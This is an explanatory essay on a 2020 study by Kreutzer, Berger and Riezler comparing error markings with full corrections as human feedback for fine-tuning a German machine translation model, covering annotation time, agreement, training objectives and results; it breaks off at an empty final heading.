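# Marking translation errors or correcting them: the 2020 study by Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler

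## The question, and the evidence before 2020

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler asked in *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) whether people can teach a machine translation system by marking the wrong words in its output, and how that compares with rewriting the output. Their ten annotators marked a sentence in about a fifth of the time they needed to rewrite one. A model trained further on the markings improved about as much as one trained on the rewritten sentences.

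Julia Kreutzer, the first author, was then finishing a doctorate at Heidelberg University on ways to improve translation models with feedback from ordinary users. The marking study is also a chapter of Kreutzer's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020). On a personal website, Kreutzer calls the doctoral work "RLHF before it was cool". In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns from people's judgments of its output. Kreutzer later worked at Google Translate and is now a senior research scientist at Cohere Labs, according to *Julia Kreutzer*, a profile on the website of Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

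### How a translation model works, and how researchers score it

A neural translation model produces a sentence one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Part of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a series of vectors. The decoder takes these vectors and the tokens produced so far, and computes a score for every token in the target vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program appends a probable token and runs the decoder again, until the sentence ends. (Most systems keep a handful of candidate sentences in play while they do this and output the best one, a procedure called beam search.) The probability of a whole translation y for a source sentence x is the product of the steps:

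p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a wrong word near the start changes the odds for everything after it.

In training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights so that each word of a human translation becomes more probable, given the source sentence and the preceding words. This requires millions of sentence pairs, which exist mainly for a few kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates, news commentary and patents. Fine-tuning continues training a model that has learned from such a collection, using a small set of sentence pairs from the domain of interest, such as TED talks or product listings.

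Researchers usually judge the result by comparing the model's hypotheses (the field's word for whatever the machine produced) with reference translations, which human translators made independently from the same source sentences. BLEU takes sequences of one, two, three and four words and computes what share of the hypothesis's sequences also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean, with a penalty for hypotheses that are too short:

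BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/h)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here h and r are the lengths of the hypothesis and the reference, and p₁ to p₄ are the four shares. Papers report the result multiplied by 100. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and for words with the same stem. TER, the translation edit rate, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts needed to turn the hypothesis into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. A lower TER is better.

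All three scores depend on one reference out of many possible ones. A source sentence in the 2020 study reads "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population." The machine's German was *Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara*, roughly "He died 63 percent of the population Hazara", and the reference was *Er tötete 63% der Hazara-Bevölkerung*. If words are split only at spaces, turning the machine's output into the five-word reference takes five edits, a TER of 100 percent. Two of those edits only change *63 Prozent* to *63%*. Real scoring programs split words more finely and work on whole test sets, but they still penalize good translations for differing from the reference.

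### What each kind of feedback gives the model

In a 2019 Heidelberg University blog post, *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Stefan Riezler, the study's third author, compared the model to a student learning to translate. A teacher sometimes gives the student a correct translation, but writing one takes effort. More often the student learns only how good an attempt was. Anyone who wants to improve a translation system with human help faces the same trade-off between how much effort the feedback takes and how much the system can learn from it.

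For the Hazara sentence, the strongest feedback is a full translation from scratch, such as the reference, which also takes the most work to produce. It gives the model a correct word for every position, but it does not show which parts of the machine's translation were right or wrong, so the model cannot learn from it that *63 Prozent* was fine.

In a correction, or post-edit, a person changes the hypothesis until it is acceptable, as in *Er tötete 63 Prozent der Hazara-Bevölkerung*. The model still gets a complete translation, now one close to its own wording, and comparing it with the hypothesis shows where the person made changes. Here the person has to find the right verb and type it. The post-edit doesn't record the reason for each change, so an edit made for taste looks the same as the repair of an error.

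Marking errors takes less work than correcting them. The annotator clicks on *starb*, perhaps also on the last two words, and goes on to the next sentence. The model receives the location of the errors but not the correct word, *tötete*. Annotators also can't mark a missing word or show that the right words are in the wrong order.

A rating of the whole sentence, such as two stars out of five, takes a single click. It applies to *Er* and *63 Prozent* as well as *starb*, so a training step based on it pushes the probability of all seven words in the same direction. Working out which parts of an output deserve the reward or the blame is called credit assignment. This gets easier with enough ratings, because *starb* for "killed" will keep appearing in bad sentences, while *Er* will appear in both good and bad ones. Ratings and markings are both weak feedback, since neither supplies the right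 answer, but a marking shows which words in a sentence are wrong without the need for many ratings, which was the reason to expect more from markings.

### Markings made by programs

Before 2020, researchers had tested that expectation only with a program standing in for the annotator. In *Touch-based Pre-post-editing of Machine Translation Output* (2015), Benjamin Marie and Aurélien Max proposed having a user pick out the correct parts of a translation, which an older, phrase-based system then uses to improve the translation over repeated rounds. They simulated the user with a program that matched the output against reference translations.

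Domingo, Peris and Casacuberta (2017), in *Segment-Based Interactive-Predictive Machine Translation*, wanted to reduce the translator's work. Their simulated user confirmed every stretch of words that the system's translation shared, in the same order, with the reference. It then deleted surplus words between confirmed stretches and typed one missing word, and the system translated again. This cycle repeated until the translation matched the reference. Compared with the usual method, in which the user corrects strictly from left to right, typing fell by up to 47 words per 100 words of translation, while mouse actions rose by 5 to 25 per 100 characters.

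The second figure looks smaller than it is because the two figures use different units. The largest saving in typing came with Chinese-to-English TED talks, where mouse actions rose by 13 per 100 characters. At five or six characters to an English word, that is roughly 70 to 80 extra mouse actions per 100 words. Whether this saves time depends on how long it takes to decide on a click and make it. Domingo and colleagues assumed that a mouse action takes less effort than typing a word, and wrote that they still had to test this with real users.

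In that design the markings steer the translation of one sentence and leave the model as it was. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, used markings to train a neural model. They started from models trained on general text and had them translate 800,000 German sentences into English and 1.5 million English e-commerce sentences into Spanish. A program then compared each output with an existing reference. Under a simple matching rule, a word counted as correct if it occurred anywhere in the reference. Under a stricter rule, only the longest unbroken run of words common to both counted. One of their models produced "The crisis is above all" where the reference had "The crisis is over", and there both rules would accept the first three words and reject the rest. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the accepted words and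 ignored the others. These were the BLEU scores:

| Further training | German–English | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Self-training | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Best sentence-level feedback | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Simulated marking, simple match | 32.2 | 37.9 |
| Simulated marking, longest run | 32.3 | 38.8 |

Self-training means fine-tuning a model on its own outputs as if they were correct, with no feedback, and it accounts for nearly half of the total gain in both language pairs. A fair test therefore has to compare markings with self-training as well as with the untouched model. The simulated markings beat both, scoring 0.9 and 3.2 points higher than self-training in the two language pairs. Fine-tuning on the references added another 2 and 3.8 points. Measured from self-training, the markings achieved between 30 and 45 percent of the gain from full references.

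Petrushkov and colleagues also added errors to the markings to imitate careless users. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unmarked made little difference. Marking wrong words as correct did more harm. When a quarter of the words marked as correct were wrong, the English–Spanish score fell from 38.8 to 37.2, and when half were wrong it fell to 35.6, the same score as self-training. Nobody knew how many of these mistakes real users would make.

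So a model can learn from clean markings in very large amounts. The simulations could show very little about human annotators, though. The program had the reference translations, and anyone who has those can train on them directly and do better. Petrushkov and colleagues conceded that their method was of no practical use for this reason. The program also rejects any valid wording that the reference doesn't contain, whereas a human annotator sees only the source sentence and the hypothesis, and may overlook an error or object to a good word. Because the simulations took no human time, the belief that marking is quick rested on intuition. No research group was going to match their scale by paying people to mark 800,000 sentences.

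### Ratings from real people

Real human feedback did exist for ratings, but the early results were discouraging. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. The experts' average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05), and the experts hardly agreed with one another. Customers gave one translated listing for bush beans a single star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. The customers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the purchase rather than the translation.

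Training on these ratings gave a BLEU score of 28.2, compared with 28.4 for the starting model, and randomised ratings gave the same 28.2. The team then fine-tuned on only the five-star translations, treating them as references. BLEU rose to about 34.4, but a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, and the whole unfiltered log gave 34.5. The ratings had therefore contributed nothing to the improvement, which came from exposure to product titles, much as in self-training.

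Word-level feedback, which customers gave without knowing it, did somewhat better in the same study. When someone typed a Spanish query and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the words in the title that matched the query. Adding this reward to training on the same log barely changed BLEU (from 34.4 to 34.5), but the model's translations matched the customers' search words more often (from 63.2 to 68.1 on the study's measure of query recall).

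The failure of the star ratings left open whether all ratings were useless or only those. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had university students with good German and English judge translations of TED talks. Sixteen students scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose the better translation in 400 pairs made from the same material. Agreement was poor in both groups. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.23 for the scores and 0.24 for the choices. Adjusting for each rater's habit of scoring high or low raised alpha for the scores to 0.28. Dropping the raters who contradicted themselves on repeated items raised it to 0.51, but left eight of the sixteen raters.

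Training directly on the five-point scores raised BLEU only from 27.0 to 27.5. The researchers therefore trained a separate model, a reward estimator, to predict the score that a person would give, and used it to rate as many fresh translations as the training required. This raised BLEU to 28.1, a gain of 1.1 points. An estimator based on the pairwise choices reached 27.8. The score-based estimator had learned from 800 translations rated by people and from 90,000 translations of other texts that a program had scored against existing references. About four in five of its training examples came from the larger pool, so it is a little generous to credit the 1.1 points to the 800 rated translations alone, as people often do. Fine-tuning on reference translations of TED talks, by comparison, could add up to 7 points.

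Kreutzer and colleagues described such ratings as "fast and cheap to elicit from non-professionals", but they did not time their raters. Other researchers had measured the effort of post-editing many times and had trained models on the results, but they had not compared it with any weaker kind of feedback. Nobody had yet asked the same people to mark some sentences and correct others, timed them, and then trained a model on both. In the dissertation, Kreutzer posed the research question "How much cheaper is weak feedback than post-edits?" and also asked how effective weak feedback would be.

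## The annotation study: effort, agreement and what people marked

For the 2020 study, Kreutzer and colleagues recruited ten native speakers of German with advanced English. Eight studied translation or interpreting and two studied computational linguistics. The researchers call them "junior professional translators", but *HumanMT*, the Heidelberg University web page where the team released the data, describes them only as university students. The students worked online for a flat fee of 100 euros, with a limit of six hours, and finished in 2 to 4.5 hours, not counting breaks.

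The team took 30 TED talks, each by a single speaker, and had a general-purpose model translate them from English to German. They dropped sentences where the model's translation was identical to the reference, which needed no annotation. Then they cut each talk into a beginning, a middle and an end, and gave each of the 90 parts to one person to annotate in one of three modes: correcting, marking, or a free choice between the two for every sentence. Everyone received nine parts from nine different talks, three for each mode, which came to about 100 sentences per mode. Only one person annotated each of these 3,120 sentences, so every figure on agreement comes from 15 sentences from another short talk, which all ten people annotated more than once.

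The screen showed one English sentence, its German translation and an instruction. People marked words by clicking on them or dragging the mouse across them, and made corrections by deleting, inserting and retyping text. Sentences appeared in the order of the talk, but without the surrounding text or the video. The instructions prohibited dictionaries and translation tools, and nobody could go back to a finished sentence. The software recorded the time and the number of clicks and keystrokes.

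### Time and effort

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one and required 42 more clicks and keystrokes. Per character of text, correcting took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes, compared with 0.03 for marking.

Simple averages can mislead here, because one slow person or one difficult talk contributes dozens of sentences. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore also fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which treats the time for each sentence as a sum:

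time = baseline + mode + person + talk + length + remainder

The person term is a separate adjustment for each annotator, the talk term for each talk, and the length term for long and for short sentences. In the model, these adjustments follow a bell curve centred on zero, and their sizes are estimated from the data. The mode term is the difference between correcting and marking that remains after these adjustments, which was 42 seconds per sentence, with p = 0.01 (the match with the 42 extra actions is a coincidence). Length mattered most among the adjustments, with sentences over 176 characters taking six times as long as shorter ones. The talk came next, with physics and evolution among the slowest topics, and the person mattered least.

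Correcting a sentence took 42 seconds longer than marking one, and five times as long, which implies roughly 10 seconds for marking and a little over 50 for correcting. At that pace, the three blocks would take about two and a half hours, which fits the time people spent.

Marking saves proportionally more actions than time because someone who marks a single word still has to read both sentences and decide whether the German is right.

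Kreutzer and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that markings "required several orders of magnitude less human annotation effort". Several orders of magnitude would be a factor of about a thousand. The measured factors are 5 for time and 20 for actions, so the claim is wrong by the study's own figures. Kreutzer repeated it in the dissertation, which also has "several magnitudes cheaper". If annotators are paid by the hour, markings should cost about a fifth as much as corrections.

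Even the factor of five may overstate the advantage of marking, because everyone corrected first, then marked, then chose freely. By the time they started marking, most had probably spent more than an hour with the interface and had seen which mistakes this model tends to make. It is hard to say how much that practice helped. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had bilingual speakers and translators mark errors in German translations, and found that people became 0.17 seconds faster with each segment. They call this a small effect, but after 100 segments it adds up to 17 seconds per segment, and a typical segment took only about half a minute. Their segments could be whole paragraphs, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the 2020 study.

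Even if practice had halved the marking time in the 2020 study, marking would still be faster than correcting. Unpractised annotators would need about 20 seconds to mark a sentence, and correcting would take two and a half times as long instead of five. The team could have measured the effect of practice by having half of the group start with marking. The count of actions is less affected by practice, which doesn't reduce the number of keystrokes needed to type *tötete*.

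### What people flagged

People judged the same model more harshly when they corrected its output than when they marked it. The correction rate is the share of the machine's words that someone marked, deleted or replaced:

| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Words flagged | 2,197 of 17,597 | 4,652 of 17,845 |
| Correction rate | 12.49% | 26.07% |
| Sentences left untouched | 273 of 1,042 | 3 of 1,035 |
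| Correction rate in free choice | 13.71% | 30.22% |

The modes used different sentences, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, because every talk supplied a part for each mode and the machine translations had similar automatic scores across the modes. Fatigue is also unlikely to explain it. The free-choice block came last, and the rate for marking rose slightly there, although many people chose to correct the sentences with structural problems.

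Kreutzer and colleagues attribute much of the gap to over-editing, which means changing a translation that was already adequate and fluent. For example, the machine translated "It was a thick forest" as *Es war ein dicker Wald*. Only *dicker* needs to change, since a dense forest in German is a *dichter Wald*. The annotator wrote *Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald*, roughly "What we had here was a dense forest". The new verb phrase is a matter of taste, and it also forces *ein* to become *einen*. The correction therefore changes three of the machine's five words, whereas marking the real error would flag only one. Annotators can easily make such changes when they are already typing, but they have less reason to object to the machine's wording when they can only mark it and not offer their own.

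The same annotators left real errors in place. In one sentence the machine had changed the software name cadnano to *Caboano*, and the annotator's correction kept the error. In another, a speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", which the reference translator took to mean the ocean as it is now. The machine translation attached "today" to "look" instead. The annotator kept this reading and rewrote the sentence as *Ich erforsche täglich die Chemie der Meere*, "I study the chemistry of the seas every day", which is arguably further from the original than the machine's version.

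Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed on. Annotators fix the obvious problems in a machine translation but leave nearby mistakes that read smoothly. Professionals also miss such mistakes. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as a negated statement or a changed number, in texts for professional post-editors, who fixed 16 to 20 percent more of these errors when the interface highlighted suspicious words.

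So the 26 percent can't serve as the true error rate, because it includes unnecessary changes and omits errors the annotators missed. Annotators couldn't have noticed some errors in either mode. For example, the machine translated "I am a nomadic artist" with the masculine *Künstler* where the reference has the feminine *Künstlerin*, but the annotators couldn't know who was speaking.

People may also have marked too little. They were paid a flat fee, so the quickest way to finish a block of markings was to submit sentences with nothing marked, and they did this for a quarter of the sentences. Many of those translations may have been fine. But people probably read a sentence less closely when they only have to click than when they have to rewrite it, and nobody checked how many errors the markings missed.

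People had no way to mark omissions or word-order errors. In translating "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife", the machine left out "ordinarily". Omissions may explain some of the 273 unmarked sentences, but they explain little of the gap in correction rates, because the rate counts only words that the machine produced, and inserting a missing word doesn't change those. Word order can contribute more to the gap, because someone who moves a verb to the end of a German sentence deletes it in one place and types it in another, which counts as a change. Several later tools handle these errors better. Kocmi and colleagues, for example, gave their annotators a special tag for omissions.

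If over-editing explained the whole gap, just over half of the changes in correcting mode were unnecessary, whereas if under-marking explained it, people in marking mode missed about half of the errors. It is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed. Apart from the 15 repeated sentences, no sentence received both a marking and a correction, and no expert established which words were wrong. The researchers picked the examples because the corrections differed from the references, so the examples don't show how common each problem was either.

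Automatic scores don't establish how much the corrections improved the translations, because the scores depend on the wording of the reference. The corrections changed a quarter of the words but raised BLEU by only 2.1 points and lowered TER by only 1 point compared with the machine's output.

I expect over-editing to be a large part of it, partly because habits differ so much between editors. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, professionals working without highlights changed 5 percent of the text in Italian and 14 percent in Dutch, although the English documents were the same and the machine translations were of comparable quality.

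Kreutzer and colleagues also compared people's markings with simulated ones, and found the simulation "overly harsh". The machine translated "Each year, it sends up a new generation of shoots" as *Jedes Jahr sendet es eine neue Generation von Shoots*, and the reference was *Jedes Jahr wachsen neue Triebe* ("Each year new shoots grow"). A program using the simple matching rule of Petrushkov and colleagues would reject six of the machine's nine words, including *eine*, *Generation* and *von*, which translate the English faithfully.

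### Agreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe, Dₒ, with the disagreement they would expect if they paired the annotations at random, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

On the 15 repeated sentences, corrections were much more consistent than markings:

| | Between annotators | Same annotator, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | 0.201 | 0.522 |
| Correcting | 0.542 | 0.820 |
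| Free choice | 0.473 | 0.775 |

Kreutzer and colleagues computed alpha on the share of words flagged in each annotated sentence. Their introduction describes the result as agreement on "which words to mark or to correct", but this share doesn't record which words were flagged. Kreutzer concedes in the dissertation that the result doesn't show whether annotators agreed on their edits, and that it ignores insertions.

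The machine's translation of the Hazara sentence, *Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara*, has seven words. If one person marks only *starb* and another marks only *Hazara*, the measure counts this as perfect agreement, although they marked different words, because each marked one word in seven. If one person marks only *starb* and another marks *starb*, *Bevölkerung* and *Hazara*, they agree about the worst error, but their shares are one in seven and three in seven. Alpha on shares can therefore be higher or lower than agreement on words. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, a later study with three professional translators, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) found more agreement on the words than on the shares.

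Untouched sentences probably partly explain the gap in agreement between the two modes. In marking mode, people had to decide whether a sentence needed any marks, and they left a quarter of the sentences unmarked. In correcting mode they changed nearly every sentence, so they rarely disagreed about whether one needed changes. The high agreement on corrections may therefore partly reflect a shared habit of rewriting.

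An alpha of 0.201 is slightly below the 0.23 to 0.28 that Heidelberg students had reached when they rated whole sentences in the 2018 study. Consistency over time was similar too: in that study, alpha for the same person was 0.40 for five-point scores and 0.51 for choices between two translations. As a verdict on the quality of a whole sentence, then, a set of markings is about as reliable as a rating. Any advantage over ratings has to come from the location of the marks, which this alpha ignores. (The inconsistency did not prevent the model from learning from the markings.)

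All of these figures are rough, because there were only fifteen sentences and the alphas for repeated markings varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.284. People were also told in the instructions that some sentences would reappear and that they should treat these consistently. Anyone who remembered their earlier answers could repeat them, so the figures for how well annotators agreed with themselves may be too high.

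### Which mode people preferred

In the free-choice block, people marked 61.9 percent of the sentences and corrected the rest. All ten annotators said they were faster when marking, and because they were paid a flat fee, working faster raised their hourly wage. Yet in the questionnaire afterwards, 60 percent said they generally preferred correcting.

The way people said they chose partly explains the contradiction. Three of them generally preferred to mark, whatever the sentence. If those three marked every sentence, the other seven marked only about 46 percent of theirs, so the overall majority for marking came from those three. One person generally corrected, and another corrected short sentences and marked long ones. The most common policy was to correct when a translation needed extra words or a different word order, and to mark when single words were wrong, because marking saved the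 effort of finding a replacement.

People did not apply this division of labour in the same way. On the repeated sentences, alpha for the choice of mode was −0.008, so they agreed no more than chance about which sentences to mark. A designer couldn't use these choices to predict which sentences are better suited to marking.

The order of the blocks also weakens the 61.9 percent as evidence, because people made their choices after some 200 sentences of compulsory work, when the quicker option must have looked attractive. The 60 percent is weaker still, since it represents six people out of ten, and ten coin tosses produce six or more heads 38 percent of the time. Participants asked for a way to mark missing words and passages that needed reordering, and some of the six might have answered differently with that option.

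### Ten people and one language pair

The small group matters less for the speed advantage. All ten people noticed it, and in the mixed-effects model, times varied less between individuals than between talks. The p-value of 0.01 still looks too low. The model adjusts for each person's overall speed but not for how much time each person saves by marking, so it treats some two thousand sentences as separate evidence about the saving, although they come from only ten people. Another group would very probably also mark faster than they correct, but the saving could well be three-fold or eight-fold.

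The ratio will also depend on the languages and the translation system. English and German differ a good deal in word order, so the pair probably produces more errors that people can't mark than a closer pair would. The 2020 annotators changed a quarter of the model's output. A better translation needs fewer keystrokes to correct but takes just as long to read, so the advantage of marking should shrink as systems improve.

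## The training experiment: what the model learned from each kind of feedback

The time saved by marking is useful only if the model can learn from the markings. To test this, Kreutzer and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had produced the German translations, once on the corrections and once on the markings.

### The two training objectives

For corrections they used the ordinary training objective, with the corrected sentence y* in place of a reference. The optimiser adjusts the network's weights to increase

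L = Σ log p(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

where x is the English sentence and the sum runs over every word of every corrected sentence. With markings there is no corrected sentence, so the sum runs over the machine's own words ŷ. Each word has a weight δ, which depends on whether the annotator marked it:

L = Σ δₜ × log p(ŷₜ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁)

Petrushkov and colleagues had given correct words a weight of 1 and all others 0. Kreutzer and colleagues tried this too, but preferred +0.5 for unmarked words and −0.5 for marked ones. The negative weight makes a marked word less probable. Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2019) had already used positive and negative rewards in *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation*, where a simulated user told the system to keep or delete words it was unsure of.

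The Hazara sentence, in which the machine wrote *Er starb* ("he died") for "He killed", shows what the two objectives do. Suppose that after *Er* the model gives *starb* a probability of 0.6 and the right word, *tötete*, 0.1, with the remaining 0.3 spread over the rest of the vocabulary (the numbers are invented). A training step then changes the score of the word in the training sentence in proportion to δ × (1 − p), and the score of every other word in proportion to −δ × p. A correction counts as a weight of 1 on *tötete*:

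| Feedback | *starb* | *tötete* | All other words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to *tötete* | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| *starb* marked, weight −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| *starb* marked, weight 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-training, weight 1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The optimiser multiplies these amounts by a small learning rate. It can change the scores only by changing the network's weights, which also affect other sentences.

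Both the correction and the −0.5 marking make *starb* less probable, but the correction raises *tötete* 18 times as strongly. The marking only spreads the probability that *starb* loses over the other words, in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model gave *verletzte* ("injured") a probability of 0.2, marking *starb* would raise *verletzte* twice as much as *tötete*. A marking therefore works best when the right word is already the model's second choice.

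The penalty is also small when the model is confident in a wrong word and large when it is not. When the model is 99 percent sure of a wrong word, the marking lowers the word's score by only 0.005. Once the word has become improbable, each further step lowers its score by almost 0.5, although there is nothing left to gain. With a correction, the changes shrink to zero as the model learns the right word. Training with penalties has no such natural end, so researchers have to keep it short or gentle. In *Learning from others’ mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2025) later developed a fine-tuning algorithm specifically for translations with marked errors.

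A marked word also stays in the sentence during training, so the model learns to produce *63 Prozent* after *Er starb* rather than after *Er tötete*. This probably does little harm, since Petrushkov and colleagues got only slightly worse results when they replaced the rejected words with random ones.

Annotators marked only one word in eight as an error, so training on their markings mostly reinforced the machine's own words, as self-training does. Much of any improvement from the markings could therefore come from this reinforcement.

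### Markings and corrections compared

The starting model was a four-layer LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. It had been trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs assembled for a news translation competition. For fine-tuning, the team had 1,035 corrected and 1,042 marked sentences. They tested the fine-tuned models on the 1,043 sentences from the free-choice block, comparing the output with reference translations.

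These test sentences come from the same 30 talks as the training sentences, so the experiment measures how well the model adapts to speakers and topics in its training data. It doesn't show whether the model would translate a new talk better.

| Fine-tuned on | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
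| Markings, weights 1 and 0 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Markings, weights +0.5 and −0.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

With about a thousand sentences each, training on markings and training on corrections produced about the same TER and BLEU scores. Corrections scored half a point higher on METEOR, the only significant difference among the three metrics. In a mixed-effects model of sentence-level TER that adjusted for the sentence, its topic and its length, markings did slightly better, lowering TER by 1.23 points from the baseline, compared with 0.96 for corrections.

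The difference between the two weightings is 0.1 TER, which is probably too small to matter, although Kreutzer and colleagues describe it as small but significant. An appendix to Kreutzer's dissertation lists results for eight pairs of weights. On one set of sentences, weights of 0.7 and −0.3 gave a TER of 57.8 and weights of 0.6 and −0.2 gave 58.4, so a slight change in the weights can move TER by much more than 0.1.

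The random markings are a weak control. The program marked each word with a probability of one half, whereas people marked an eighth of the words. Its markings were therefore in the wrong places, and there were also four times too many of them. Shuffling the annotators' marks within each sentence would have isolated the value of marking the right words.

The most important comparison for anyone with a fixed budget is between all 1,042 markings and a fifth of the corrections, or about 200 sentences, because the two take about the same time to collect. Training on the markings gave results that were half a point better in both TER and BLEU, and the same in METEOR. This is the study's best evidence that marking errors can be a better use of annotators' time than correcting them.

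Kreutzer and colleagues also fine-tuned on random subsets of 125 to 875 sentences and plotted TER against annotation time. They concluded that markings become more efficient than corrections from about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of annotation. The marking data probably do not reach that far, since all 1,042 markings, at about 10.5 seconds each, took about 11,000 seconds. The corrections took about 54,000 seconds, which fits the plot's time axis of roughly 60,000 seconds.

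The break-even point therefore seems to be extrapolated to about twice the length of the marking curve. It also conflicts with the budget comparison, in which markings already gave better results at 11,000 seconds. The results for each approach come from only a few training runs, and those for markings varied more than those for corrections, so the break-even point could be almost anywhere. According to Kreutzer, the released data include detailed logs of the annotators' work, which should be enough to check the times.

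### How much of the gain came from people

The conference paper has no self-training control, although Petrushkov and colleagues had already shown how much self-training can contribute. Kreutzer added one in the dissertation, along with fine-tuning on reference translations of the same sentences:

| Training sentences | Fine-tuned on | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking block | Machine's own output | 57.8 | 24.1 | 43.7 |
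| Marking block | Output with human markings | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Marking block | References | 55.9 | 25.2 | 44.4 |
| Correction block | Machine's own output | 57.4 | 24.6 | 43.9 |
| Correction block | Human corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Correction block | References | 56.1 | 25.2 | 44.3 |

Training on markings improved TER by 1.2 points, BLEU by 0.7 and METEOR by 1.5 over the baseline. Self-training on the same sentences, without the annotators' marks, improved them by 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0. The marks added the remaining 0.4 points of TER and 0.5 points each of BLEU and METEOR, which is a third of the total gain in TER and METEOR and about 70 percent of the gain in BLEU.

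The result is worse for corrections. The annotators spent about 15 hours rewriting the sentences, but by TER and BLEU the model learned just as much from self-training on its own unedited output. On METEOR, corrections accounted for 0.8 points of the 2.0-point gain.

Kreutzer calls the gains from self-training "surprisingly high" and takes the extra half point from markings as confirmation that the annotators' credit assignment helped. The comparison is fair because the sentences were the same and only the marks differed. But half a point is very little here, because choosing a different thousand sentences from the same talks made as much difference. Without any human involvement, self-training on the correction block beat self-training on the marking block by 0.4 points of TER and 0.5 points of BLEU.

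Self-training also complicates the budget comparison. Someone with time for only 200 corrections could also train the model on its own output for the other 800 sentences, without any more human work. Nobody tested this combination, but it might well have matched the markings, since 200 corrections and self-training each came within half a point of them on TER and BLEU.

References did better than either kind of feedback on TER and BLEU. They raised BLEU by 1.1 points over self-training, while markings raised it by 0.5, or 45 percent as much. Petrushkov and colleagues had found a similar share with simulated markings on roughly a thousand times as many sentences. The agreement is encouraging, but the 2020 gains are so small that an error of 0.2 points in either would change the percentage a lot.

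Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that corrections did poorly because people who over-edit teach the model wordings that are good but unlike the references, so its TER and BLEU scores understate its quality. On METEOR, which accepts synonyms, corrections did better than markings or even references. Over-editing helps explain why corrections did worse than references, but it is a less convincing explanation for their tie with self-training. The corrections were 2.1 BLEU points closer to the references than the machine's output was, so training on them should have brought the model closer too.

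### Does the position of the marks matter?

To test how much the location of the errors matters, Kreutzer and colleagues converted each sentence's markings into a single weight shared by all its words. This gave a TER of 57.6, a BLEU of 24.5 and a METEOR of 43.8. Word-level markings with weights of 1 and 0 scored almost the same (57.5, 24.4 and 44.0), and those with penalties scored slightly better (57.4, 24.6 and 44.2). So in this experiment, weighting words individually made hardly any difference.

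However, both the paper and the dissertation define these whole-sentence weights as the number of marked or corrected words divided by sentence length. Elsewhere in both texts, the same ratio measures how bad a translation is. Under this formula, a flawless sentence would get a weight of 0 and a completely wrong one a weight of 1, so the model would learn most from its worst translations. Petrushkov and colleagues had used whole-sentence weights that rise with quality, and Kreutzer and colleagues probably intended the same. If they did, the average weight for the marked sentences was about 0.87, and the method was nearly the same as self-training.

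Training on whole-sentence weights derived from the corrections gave the same three scores (57.4, 24.6 and 44.7) as training on the corrections themselves. According to the paper, one model trained on the corrected wording and the other on the machine's own output, with a weight for each sentence. Identical results on all three measures are possible, but odd enough that these experiments need rerunning before anyone bases an argument on them.

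Kreutzer had a program mark every word that would have to change to turn the machine's output into the reference. A model trained on these simulated markings scored 57.5, 24.3 and 43.5. Human markings did better by 0.1 to 0.7 points, which fits the earlier finding that simulation rejects good words. A second program derived markings from the human corrections, and a model trained on those scored 57.7, 24.3 and 43.7, slightly worse on every measure than self-training on the correction block. Markings derived this way penalize every word that an annotator changed for reasons of taste, as well as the real errors. Converting existing corrections into markings is therefore a poor substitute for asking people to mark errors.

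### What human judges thought

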